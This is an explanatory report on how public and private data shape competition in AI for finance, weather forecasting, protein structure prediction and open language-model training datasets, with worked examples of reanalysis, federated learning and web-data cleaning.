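The US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes companies' filings in its free EDGAR database. Researchers have turned some of these filings into training datasets, such as EDGAR-CORPUS, which contains annual reports going back to 1993. *FinGPT* (2023), an open-source project, gives developers tools for collecting text from 19 news sources, 8 social media sources and 3 sources of filings, along with 4 academic datasets.

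Open datasets of labelled examples have probably helped entrants more than extra text has. The developers of FinMA, an open model, fine-tuned a general model on such examples and reported better results than GPT-4 and BloombergGPT on several tasks. But *Large Language Model Adaptation for Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2024) notes that, for tasks with few examples, they paired each example with the same ten instructions, which made the dataset larger but not more varied.

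None of this gives an entrant today's bond prices or analysts' latest profit forecasts. The owners sell that information, which is valuable because it is current, so a dataset downloaded last year can't replace it.

### Data to learn from and data to consult

A company can use data to train a model, or it can let a finished model search the data when someone asks a question. The choice matters because training data can go out of date, as an example in Bloomberg's paper shows. Wu and colleagues asked several models to name companies' chief executives. GPT-NeoX named Citigroup's former chief executive, who had left in 2021, while BloombergGPT correctly named his successor. BloombergGPT also named the head of Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators closed in March 2023, the month the paper came out. The model's newest financial training documents were from July 2022.

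Retraining is a slow and expensive way to keep a model up to date. BloombergGPT's training run took 53 days, and *FinGPT* puts its cost at $2.67 million. Even if Bloomberg had started a new run as soon as each one finished, the model's data would always have been at least 53 days old, while stock prices change many times a second.

Training also doesn't store facts reliably. Suppose a bank lends to a company on condition that the company's debt stays below four times its annual earnings. If the company earns $1 billion a year, it meets the condition with $3.96 billion of debt but breaks it with $4.04 billion. A model trained on thousands of loan agreements can interpret the condition, but it needs the company's latest accounts to check it, because a figure of "about $4 billion" is too imprecise.

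Bloomberg had already worked around this problem. Given three examples, BloombergGPT could turn "Get me the last price and market cap for Apple" into a command that fetches both figures from Bloomberg's database. The model needed Apple's stock symbol and the names of the database fields to write the command, but not the price.

A general-purpose model can make good use of data it has never trained on. *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* tested how well one could forecast companies' earnings from their accounts. The model did better than the median financial analyst and about as well as a neural network trained specially for the task. The paper also checked that the model was not just remembering what had happened to the companies.

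Each addition to a model's training data tends to improve it less than the last, but data the model looks up doesn't lose value in the same way. If a service has the financial statements of 99% of companies, its model may have learned all it needs about accounting, but the service still can't answer questions about the other 1%. Customers can therefore keep paying for an archive every year even if it would add almost nothing as extra training data.

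### How vendors sell data to AI products

Financial data companies increasingly sell access in a form that AI products can use directly. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside data and software. In the example of the loan, it could work like this:

1. A bank employee asks an AI assistant whether the borrower is close to its debt limit.
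2. The assistant sends the data company a request for the borrower's latest debt and earnings.
3. The data company's server checks that the bank has paid for this information and returns the figures.
4. The assistant calculates the ratio and answers, with the source and date of each figure.

A data company that sells an AI assistant access to its database doesn't give the assistant's developer a copy of the whole database, so it has less to fear from selling to a possible competitor. It can charge for continuing access and cut it off later. It loses that control once a model trained on the data is public. Bloomberg decided not to release BloombergGPT partly because people might extract the archive from the model's parameters.

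Bloomberg (2026) announced an MCP service in September that connects its licensed data to clients' own AI applications. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), another large data company, lets customers' AI tools request and evaluate its data (Bowie, 2026, *Firms get AI access to LSEG data via DataBP admin layer*). In July 2025, FactSet and S&P Global were among the first data companies Anthropic connected to its Claude assistant for financial firms. The Swiss exchange operator SIX is betting that AI agents will need context and a record of where each figure came from (Raman Jones, 2026, *SIX is preparing its data for clients that aren’t people*).

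Demand for financial data prepared for AI seems to be growing. Wilder (2026), in *S&P Global Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports that S&P Global's revenue rose 7% and that the company cited this demand. But on the same day, S&P Global (2026) announced a strategic review of Capital IQ (its company research platform) and related data businesses. Its shares fell about 4%, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P Global Drops 4.2% Despite Earnings Beat as Spin Review Spooks Investors* (2026) attributes to the review. Capital IQ sells both data and software for searching it, and investors may worry that an AI assistant could replace the software. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) describes owners of financial data and sellers of workflow software as competing for the same Wall Street technology budgets.

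### What an entrant still needs

A start-up can sell an AI financial analyst without training it on an archive like Bloomberg's, but it needs current data. If a bank already subscribes to LSEG or FactSet, the start-up may be able to connect its product to that subscription instead of buying the data itself. It then depends, as Harvey does with LexisNexis, on a company that may sell a competing assistant.

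Raman Jones (2026) reports in *Data vendors are vagueposting about MCP prices* that exchanges and data companies are charging for AI access without saying how much. This makes it hard to judge whether the cost of data keeps start-ups out. A data company could charge a potential competitor so much that the competitor had no chance of making a profit.

A company that wanted to compete with Bloomberg as a supplier of data would have a harder time. It could download US filings for free and pay exchanges for current prices, as Bloomberg does, but it couldn't go back and record data from earlier years. To test whether buying shares after analysts raised their forecasts would have made money in 2015, for example, an investor needs the forecasts as they stood on each day of that year. Only companies that were saving them at the time have that record, so a new competitor would have to license it from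 one of them.

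## Weather forecasting from a public archive

Past weather, like analysts' past forecasts, can't be recorded after the event, but anyone can download a detailed reconstruction of it, called ERA5, for free. ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments set up in the 1970s and still mostly fund. Since 2022, companies with little history in weather forecasting have used ERA5 to train AI models that outperform ECMWF's physics-based system, long regarded as the best in the world.

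### What ERA5 is

ERA5 is a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model. The model is a program that calculates how air moves, warms and cools. It needs the temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a grid, but real measurements come from scattered weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites. ECMWF fills in the grid in three steps:

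1. The physical model makes a short forecast.
2. Software compares the forecast with the measurements from the same twelve hours.
3. The software adjusts the forecast's starting point until the model fits the measurements as closely as their reliability justifies.

Suppose the forecast puts the air over a patch of the Atlantic at 14°C, and a ship there reports 16°C. If such forecasts are typically wrong by 1°C and the ship's thermometer by 0.5°C, the standard formula gives the ship's reading four times as much weight as the forecast, for an estimate of 15.6°C. The physical model then spreads the correction to places without a ship, because warmer air also affects the pressure and wind nearby.

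Forecasters call the result an analysis and use it to start the next forecast. To make a reanalysis, ECMWF repeats this work for decades of old measurements, using the same version of the model throughout. Otherwise, a sudden change in the record might only mean that ECMWF had upgraded its software.

ECMWF says ERA5 covers every hour since January 1940, on a grid with points 31 km apart and 137 levels up to 80 km high. Data for each day appears about five days later. The licence allows anyone to reuse and redistribute the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. The older years are less reliable. *AtmoRep* (2023), which describes an early AI weather model, used only data from after 1979, when satellite observations improved the record.

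No company could have built this archive alone. Public agencies around the world launched the balloons and satellites and shared the readings, and a company founded today can't go back and collect readings from 1985. Instruments also age and fail, so somebody has to keep checking them. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF finds faulty instruments by comparing incoming readings with its short forecasts.

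A rich company could perhaps have made its own reanalysis from the public readings, but it would have struggled to profit from it. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) cites a study that conservatively estimates ERA5's value to society at more than €1 billion a year, but many who benefit are researchers who probably couldn't pay much. ECMWF is now making a successor with a 14 km grid and expects to publish the first part in late 2027, so entrants will get a better archive, also for free.

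### How outsiders overtook the physical model

A weather model trained on ERA5 learns to take the archive's record of the atmosphere at one moment and predict the record for, say, six hours later. To forecast a week ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors build up. The Chinese technology company Huawei reduced this problem in its model Pangu-Weather by training four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A week's forecast then takes seven 24-hour steps instead of 28 six-hour steps.

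Pangu-Weather and two models from Google DeepMind established that AI could compete with ECMWF's physical system. The table gives their original results.

| Model | Years of ERA5 used for training | Test year | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather (2022) | 1979–2017 | 2018 | ECMWF's single forecast | More accurate on all variables tested |
| GraphCast (2023) | 1979–2017 | 2018 | ECMWF's single forecast | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 targets |
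| GenCast (2024) | 1979–2018 | 2019 | ECMWF's ensemble | More accurate on 97% of 1,320 targets |

An ensemble is a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points, which shows how uncertain the outlook is. A target is one quantity at one height, forecast a set time ahead, such as the temperature near the ground in three days. Results on different targets are closely related, because a model that predicts wind well three days ahead will usually predict it well four days ahead too. The percentages therefore make the evidence look stronger than it was.

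In *Pangu-Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) also tested their model under favourable conditions. They scored it against ERA5, the same archive it had learned from, and started its forecasts from ERA5 data that a real forecaster would not have had until five days later. Still, the improvement was large, with an error 11% lower than that of ECMWF's physical model on a standard measure of air pressure patterns five days ahead.

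FourCastNet, an earlier model from the chip company Nvidia and its partners, was trained on the same archive, but its error on that measure was 39% higher than ECMWF's. ERA5 had been available for years by then. Free data made Pangu-Weather possible, but better methods and faster chips determined when an AI model would outperform the physical one.

Training was affordable for many companies. Huawei trained four networks, each on 192 graphics chips (GPUs) for about 15 days, which comes to about 276,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $550,000. In 2022 Ryan Keisler, working alone, trained a coarser model on ERA5 in under a week with a single GPU. On a coarse grid, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the American and European physical models.

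### ECMWF's own AI system

ECMWF had ERA5 before anyone else, along with a physical model and expert staff, but outsiders were the first to beat its forecasts with AI. ECMWF then moved quickly, and its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) began issuing single forecasts in February 2025 and ensembles of 51 that July. ECMWF added forecasts of waves and snow cover in May 2026.

AIFS now beats ECMWF's physical model on most variables, with 5–15% lower errors in forecasts several days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The AI ensemble is up to 25% better than the physical one but does worse high in the atmosphere. Its developers first trained it on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then on ECMWF's more recent operational analyses, which come from newer versions of the physical model.

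Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, found that AIFS underestimated hurricane winds by almost 29 knots on average in 2025. They trained a small additional model on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict and correct AIFS's errors. On the 2025 storms, the correction reduced the average underestimate to about 2 knots and made the forecasts about as accurate as Google's. This was a test on past storms, but it suggests that a small team can fix a serious weakness in someone else's model without retraining it.

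### DeepMind's hurricane model

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and a public database of nearly 5,000 past storms. The company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

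DeepMind's model predicts how strong a storm will become using data on a grid of 28 km squares, about a hundred times coarser than traditional models use for this. Forecasters had expected to need a very fine grid, and the model's developers say they don't fully understand why the coarse one is enough. This helps entrants, because the free archive is about equally coarse.

The US National Hurricane Center has used DeepMind's model since 2025. The center's review of the 2025 season says that its official forecasts of storms' paths beat most models, though DeepMind's did slightly better at short range. However, Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, says that DeepMind's model was better at most time ranges.

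DeepMind's model had a clearer lead in 2026. Through September 6, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and both were less accurate than a method that combines several models and corrects their biases. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

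The center's forecasters can see DeepMind's prediction before they make their own, so the official forecasts are not an independent competitor. Lowry also explains that the forecasters avoid sudden changes, even if this makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate, because people use them to plan evacuations. A model that moves a storm's predicted path back and forth every six hours may be accurate on average but hard to act on.

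In August 2026, Google released the model's weights and code under licences that allow commercial use. An entrant can therefore start with a leading hurricane model as well as the archive. But Google's newest system, WeatherNext 3, is better. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system was roughly 10% more accurate than AIFS for conditions above the ground in the first week of a forecast, though the comparison covered only six weeks. Google's list of downloadable models includes WeatherNext 2 but not WeatherNext 3.

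### Large companies and start-ups

Many of the leading AI weather models came from Huawei, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. These companies were rich but new to weather forecasting, where the incumbents were mostly public agencies. Their success is good evidence that the agencies' long experience did not prevent newcomers from competing. It is weaker evidence that small companies could compete, because they can download the same data but can't hire as many researchers or run as many experiments.

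Start-ups have entered too. Keisler co-founded Brightband, which builds AI forecasts for businesses, and the Swiss company Jua sells forecasts to energy traders. Free data reduces the cost of making a forecast for their competitors as well, and ECMWF and Google give away good forecasts, so a start-up with a slightly better global forecast may find few people willing to pay for it.

A start-up may do better to sell something more specific than a general weather forecast. For example, the owner of a wind farm wants to know how much electricity it will produce tomorrow evening, which depends on the turbines as well as the wind. A start-up could learn this relationship from a few years of the farm's output records. Here the useful private data belongs to the customer, who can give it to any supplier.

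Weather forecasting also has little of the data feedback loop that people worry about in web search. A forecast with a million readers produces no more measurements of the atmosphere than one with a hundred, and new weather records accumulate at the same rate for everyone. As with the Landsat images, a company can use the public data successfully without leaving less for its rivals or getting better data in the future.

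### Dependence on today's measurements

ERA5 is good for training a model but arrives too late to start a forecast. Most AI models need a current analysis to start one, usually from ECMWF's physical system. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) therefore calls these models "reanalysis emulators rather than standalone forecasting systems". WeatherNext 3 adds recent satellite images but still starts with two of ECMWF's analyses.

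ECMWF makes an analysis every six hours and needs time to collect and process the measurements, so even the latest available one describes the atmosphere 6 to 12 hours earlier. WeatherNext 3 uses satellite images that are only about an hour old, which let it issue a new forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues found that hourly updates gave 2–3 hours more warning of rain than updates every six hours.

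A change in the physics-based forecasting system can also worsen the forecasts of AI models that rely on it. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* explains that ECMWF had to adapt AIFS when it upgraded its system in May 2026, and that some scores still fell, most of all in the Arctic. ECMWF could test AIFS on the new system before the switch, but a start-up that missed the change might not know why its forecasts had become worse.

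This dependence doesn't currently keep anyone out. ECMWF has licensed its current data for free reuse since October 2025, although it charges for delivering the most detailed version. The greater risk is that governments will collect less data. In 2025 the US National Weather Service reduced balloon launches at several sites because it was short of staff. Such cuts affect every forecaster who uses the shared measurements, and even a company with a better AI model can't replace the lost data.

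### Forecasting from raw observations

Several groups are trying to forecast without an analysis by training models directly on measurements. This is difficult because the measurements are irregular. A satellite passes over different places at different times, a balloon takes readings as it rises, and a thermometer may stop working. A reanalysis has already turned such measurements into a complete grid.

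Some systems still rely partly on the reanalysis. FuXiWeather2 starts its forecasts from raw observations, but its developers trained it on both observations and reanalysis. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), Microsoft researchers instead built regional forecasts directly from local observations, and they present this as a simpler way to set up a local service. They also note that others have struggled to make accurate, detailed forecasts without reanalyses.

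ECMWF has a global prototype that takes the last 30 hours of measurements, in six-hour steps, and predicts what the instruments will measure next. It uses neither a current analysis nor a reanalysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that the prototype can produce a forecast within minutes of receiving new measurements, and that updates every half hour may be possible. So far the prototype uses only some of the available instruments.

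If this approach works well enough, an entrant will no longer need anyone's physical model, but it will still need the measurements. ECMWF's prototype gets them from ECMWF's own system, which collects and processes observations every ten minutes. An entrant would have to build a similar system or find someone to supply the processed data. It might also have trouble getting permission to use some of the data. Airlines, for example, restrict who can use readings from their planes.

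A few companies now collect their own measurements. WindBorne Systems flies balloons that stay up for days and trains its own forecasting model, and Tomorrow.io has launched weather satellites. If private measurements made forecasts much better, these companies could gain the kind of advantage that ERA5 removed. For now, their data adds to a public network that already supplies millions of observations a day. A private balloon probably improves forecasts most over an ocean with few other instruments, and a company could estimate the improvement by running the same model with and without the balloon's readings.

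These companies may not want to keep their measurements private, because public agencies are among their natural customers. WindBorne has sold balloon data to the US government. When an agency uses such data in its analysis and publishes the result, competitors get some of the benefit.

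## Protein structures in public and company hands

Like weather forecasters with ERA5, biologists have a free archive that no company could have built alone. The Protein Data Bank contains more than 240,000 measured structures, mostly of proteins, and Google DeepMind used it to predict structures better than scientists who had worked on the problem for decades. But drug companies also have large private collections of structures that show how candidate drugs attach to proteins, and the public archive has relatively few of these. In 2026 five companies reported how much their private structures had improved an open model.

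### What a structure is and what it costs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its structure is a list of where its atoms are. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Biologists call the attached molecule a ligand. A chemist who can see the pocket can redesign the ligand to fit it better.

Laboratories can cheaply read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but measuring the protein's shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, scientists make a large amount of the protein, crystallize it, fire X-rays at the crystals and work out the atoms' positions from the pattern of scattered rays. Some proteins never form usable crystals. *Impact of structural biology and the protein data bank* lists electron microscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance as the main alternatives.

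*Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* cites a 2009 estimate of about $70,000 per structure, even for laboratories set up to measure many of them. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* estimates that reproducing the whole archive would cost around $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 for each structure it held at the time. The first structure of a protein is usually the most expensive. Once a drug company can reliably crystallise a protein, it can add different candidate drugs to the crystals, so a single project may produce dozens of structures.

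### Why scientists give their structures away

The Protein Data Bank began in 1971 with seven structures, and organisations in the United States, Europe and Japan now run it jointly, according to *Protein Data Bank*. More than 60,000 scientists have contributed, and anyone may use the data for any purpose. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* credits this freedom with letting structure prediction grow into its own field.

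Scientists contribute partly because journals and grant agencies require them to deposit a structure before they publish work based on it, as *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* explains. The same paper puts the archive's budget at about $5 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of the measurements. However, the rule covers only published work, so a drug company doesn't have to deposit a structure it doesn't publish.

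### How DeepMind used the archive

In 2020 Google DeepMind, known for programs that played games such as Go, entered its model AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that have been newly measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of a measurement and far ahead of the academic groups that had long led the field. Two of the model's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

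AlphaFold 2 learned from the archive's structures and from public databases of amino-acid sequences. Biologists noticed early on that proteins with similar sequences have similar shapes, according to Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), in *AlphaFold two years on*. A model can also use sequences from many species to infer which amino acids are close together in the folded protein, because when two amino acids touch, a change in one often comes with a change in the other.

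The final training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. At an assumed $1 per core-hour, it would have cost about $34,000, though DeepMind spent far more on staff and earlier experiments. DeepMind had no structures of its own, so it could not have competed without the archive. But its academic rivals could download the same structures, so free data doesn't explain why DeepMind won.

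### Open versions of AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how a protein fits together with DNA or a drug, a task researchers call co-folding. At first people could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions and banned commercial use. DeepMind released the code that November and offered the parameters to academics on request, but drug companies still couldn't use them commercially. The terms also affect research. *BioEmu2* (2026) left AlphaFold 3 out of its tests for licensing reasons.

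DeepMind had described its method in a paper, and anyone could download the protein structures used to train the model. Other teams soon built their own versions.

| Model | Developer | First release | What others can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | Parameters and the software to run them |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | Parameters, training code and data |
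| OpenFold3 | A non-profit consortium | October 2025 | Parameters and, since March 2026, training data and code |

Boltz-1 appeared six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, and its developers trained it with about a quarter of the computing DeepMind had used for AlphaFold 3. *Pearl* (2025), which presents a rival model, compared a version called Boltz-1x with AlphaFold 3 on a public test. A prediction succeeded if it was physically possible and placed the drug within 2 ångströms of its true position, slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond. With five attempts at each case, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 74.4% and Boltz-1x on 74.3%. When the OpenFold Consortium released its training data, it said OpenFold3 was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of prediction.

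Independent teams still needed money for computing. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that OpenFold, an open competitor to Google, needed millions of dollars' worth of computing, and that established drug companies helped pay for it because they didn't want to depend on Google. In return, the companies got early access and some say over the research.

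Each open release also made the next one easier. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) thank the teams behind AlphaFold, OpenFold and ByteDance's Protenix for code used in their own open model, OpenDDE. In May 2026 the non-profit Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which companies can also use without restrictions, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026).

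Boltz's founders have since turned it into a company. Its early models are still free, but it charges for the newer ones, and six of the world's twenty largest drug companies now pay for its platform. It raised $110 million in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026). So a team with no private archive entered the market and won large customers within two years. Boltz can also buy some of the data it lacks. Excelra (2026), which sells curated drug data, says Boltz trained part of a new model on Excelra's records of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs.

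### What the public archive lacks

Only about 10,600 of the archive's 240,000 structures include an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris sells software for training models on private data, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage, but independent tests also suggest that models perform poorly where public examples are scarce.

In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues at the University of Basel created the Runs N' Poses benchmark to test whether co-folding models had learned general rules or were mostly recalling similar examples. It contains 2,600 high-quality structures of proteins with ligands, all published after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) describes three ways to measure how closely a test case resembles the training data: the protein's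 sequence, the ligand's chemical make-up, and a score from 0 to 100 designed for the benchmark. That score compares the binding pocket and the ligand's position in it with those in the training examples.

Škrinjar and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply as similarity fell, for every model they tested. Newer models have the same problem. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four models on 90 ligands that scored below 20 for similarity. AlphaFold 3 got 26 right, ESMFold2 25, Protenix 19 and OpenDDE 14. AlphaFold 3's success rate on these ligands was 29%, compared with 74% on the whole benchmark in the Pearl comparison. The two studies scored predictions differently, so the real drop may be somewhat larger or smaller. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, points out that Pearl also does much worse on unfamiliar pockets and ligands, although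 it had the best overall results at the time.

Unfamiliar proteins might just be harder to predict, for instance because they are more flexible. But another Basel group found more direct evidence of memorisation. When the researchers made physically important changes to the proteins, the models' predictions hardly changed, according to the Chinese news site NetEase's *Drug Companies' Private Data Is Becoming the Strongest Fuel for AI Drug Discovery* (2026).

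This weakness affects drug companies more than the overall scores suggest, because a company looking for a new kind of medicine often chooses a protein that few people have studied.

### Training on private structures without pooling them

For decades, drug companies have measured the structures of proteins with their own candidate drugs attached. Publishing these structures could show competitors which diseases and molecules a company is working on. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes AbbVie's head of computational drug discovery, who told Nature that companies hold exactly the data missing from the public archive, the Protein Data Bank. NetEase relays an industry estimate that these private collections together may be larger than the public one.

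AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started a joint project to train OpenFold3 on their structures in March 2025, as Apheris (2025) announced. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October. They used federated learning, a way to train one model on several companies' data without bringing the data together:

1. A central server sends every company the same copy of the model.
2. Each company trains its copy for a few steps on its own structures, on its own computers.
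3. Each company sends back its adjusted parameters but no structures.
4. The server averages the parameters and sends out the new version, and the process starts again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50. A company with 6,000 structures adjusts it to 0.56, and one with 2,000 adjusts it to 0.52. If the server weights each company by its number of structures, the new value is 0.55. The averaged model draws on both collections, though neither company has seen the other's.

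The companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on another 1,056, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*. The table combines its results with NetEase's figures for Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison. The middle column shows how often each model got most of the distances between the drug and the surrounding protein right, and the last column shows how often it placed the drug within 2 ångströms of its true position.

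| Model | Contact between drug and protein | Drug's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the private training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after the private training | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The private training raised OpenFold3's scores by 16.5 and 17.9 percentage points. The privately trained model beat Boltz-2 by about 11 points on contacts and 10 on position. It also beat every model that a single company had trained only on its own structures, so even a large drug company gained from its competitors' data.

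Some of OpenFold3's improvement could have come from newer public structures. To check, the researchers trained another copy only on public data, up to November 2025. NetEase reports that this copy did clearly worse than the federated one, so the private structures must have made a real difference.

The result has had little outside scrutiny. The companies tested the model on their own structures rather than on public benchmarks, and they did not compare it with the newest closed systems. They did try to make the test fair by choosing projects that other members were unlikely to have in their training data. Gabriele Corso, who runs Boltz, finds the result plausible because Boltz's models improved markedly when trained on drug companies' data.

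An earlier federated project by ten drug companies, which ran from 2019 to 2022, achieved only modest gains. NetEase attributes the difference mainly to a better starting model and better training methods. If that is right, the companies' archives became much more useful once academics had built an open model to train on them.

Members will keep the new model to themselves. Federated learning removes one obstacle to cooperation between incumbents, but it doesn't give an entrant any of their data. It may leave the entrant further behind than when each incumbent trained alone.

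### Isomorphic's closed system

Private structures may not be the only way to improve accuracy on unfamiliar cases. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, and said it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of such cases. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads OpenFold3's development, told Scientific American that these cases are "the really hard problem" and that Isomorphic must have done something new.

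Isomorphic has kept the method secret. It works with large drug companies, including Eli Lilly and Novartis, and outsiders don't know whether it trained the system on any partner's structures. If the improvement came from a better method, an entrant might eventually reproduce it, as Boltz and others did with AlphaFold 3. If it came from partners' data, an entrant would need similar partners. Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, so it can also afford to measure many structures itself.

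### New public structures

Britain's government is funding a more direct solution called OpenBind. The project, led by the country's Diamond Light Source X-ray laboratory, aims to measure more than 500,000 structures of proteins bound to ligands in five years and publish all of them.

OpenBind released its first model and 717 new structures in August 2026. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports how often at least one of the model's 25 best predictions was correct. This happened in 92.2% of cases for an enzyme from a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease, and in 28.2% for FatA, a plant enzyme. The FatA rate was twice that of OpenFold3 but lower than that of Protenix. For the enzymes that the dengue and Zika viruses use to copy themselves, the rate was below 8%. These enzymes are flexible and unlike the training examples,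 and the models often placed the drug in the wrong pocket.

Eli Lilly offers entrants another way to benefit from private data. Since September 2025, qualifying small companies have been able to use 18 of its models for free if they contribute their own data. Lilly trained the models on data that it says cost $1 billion to produce. Entrants get much of the value of Lilly's data without seeing it, but each contribution they make helps improve an incumbent's models.

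### How much accuracy private data adds

The best available estimate of the incumbents' advantage is the 10 or 11 points by which their federated model beat Boltz-2, the best public model. For every hundred drugs in the companies' test, the federated model put about ten more in the right place. The two models also differ in design, so the private data could account for more or less than ten points.

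The advantage may extend beyond drugs. The federated model also got better at predicting how proteins attach to each other, although it wasn't trained to do so. It succeeded in 62.6% of 443 cases, compared with about 40% for public models.

The learning curve predicts gains of roughly this size. Apheris says the private structures about tripled the supply of drug-related examples. With β = 0.3, tripling the data removes 28% of a model's avoidable error, and the share of misplaced drugs fell by 25%, from 71.1% to 53.2%. The comparison is rough, since the curve may not apply to this measure and some misplaced drugs may be impossible to predict. If the comparison holds, halving the remaining failures would take about ten times as many structures, or some 300,000.

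If OpenBind met its goal, entrants could download more drug-related structures than the five companies contributed to their project. The number alone won't be enough, because training a model on hundreds of structures of one protein may do little to improve its predictions for others. When OpenBind's researchers trained models on small molecules attached to a particular protein, the improvement varied from protein to protein. Drug companies' archives cover decades of different projects, so a public programme would have to study a similarly wide range of proteins to replace them.

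## Open text datasets for language models

An entrant can download billions of web pages, unlike the protein structures that drug companies keep private. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been copying public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. The raw copies are poor training data because much of the text is menus, advertising, spam and repetition. The leading AI companies don't publish how they clean it, but since 2020 volunteers, non-profits and companies have released cleaned collections, the largest of which contains about 15 trillion tokens. The best fully open models now perform nearly as well as some open-weight models of the same size whose developers keep their data secret.

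### From web page to training data

Common Crawl's copy of a web page on how to mend a bicycle puncture would contain the instructions along with a menu, a cookie notice, adverts and a lot of code. A developer who wants to train a model on such pages goes through about six steps, and free tools exist for all of them.

| Step | What happens to the puncture page | Some free tools |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Software keeps the instructions and drops the menu and adverts | Trafilatura, Resiliparse, olmOCR (for PDFs) |
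| Removal of duplicates | Software keeps one copy and deletes those on other sites | Duplodocus, DataTrove, NeMo Curator |
| Quality filtering | A small model scores the page, and the developer keeps it if the score is high enough | datamap-rs, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers |
| Rewriting | A language model turns the instructions into questions and answers | Data Designer, any suitable open-weight model |
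| Mixing | The developer decides how often to use the page, and how much code, maths and research to add | Ai2's Dolma 3 recipes |
| Testing | The developer trains small models on rival versions of the data | OLMES, LM Evaluation Harness |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built olmOCR, Duplodocus and datamap-rs for its own models, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues explain in *Olmo 3* (2025). It also released Decon, which removes test questions from training data so that memorized answers don't inflate a model's score.

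Comparing every pair of pages to find duplicates is impractical, because a billion pages make about 500 million billion pairs. A common method called MinHash breaks each page into short runs of words and applies about a hundred formulas, each of which turns every run into a number. For each formula, the software keeps only the smallest number it produces for the page. Two pages that share 90% of their runs will match on about 90% of these numbers, so the software can find near-copies by looking up matching numbers instead of comparing whole pages.

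Quality filtering removes far more text. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used the open-weight model Llama 3 to grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. It then trained a much smaller model to imitate those grades and ran it on 15 trillion tokens of web text. Keeping only the pages that scored at least 3 removed more than 90% of the text.

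Rewriting can make the remaining text more useful. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes how NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and used Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, to write a question about each one. When NVIDIA added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, that model's score on a multiple-choice version of a factual test rose from 40% to 50%.

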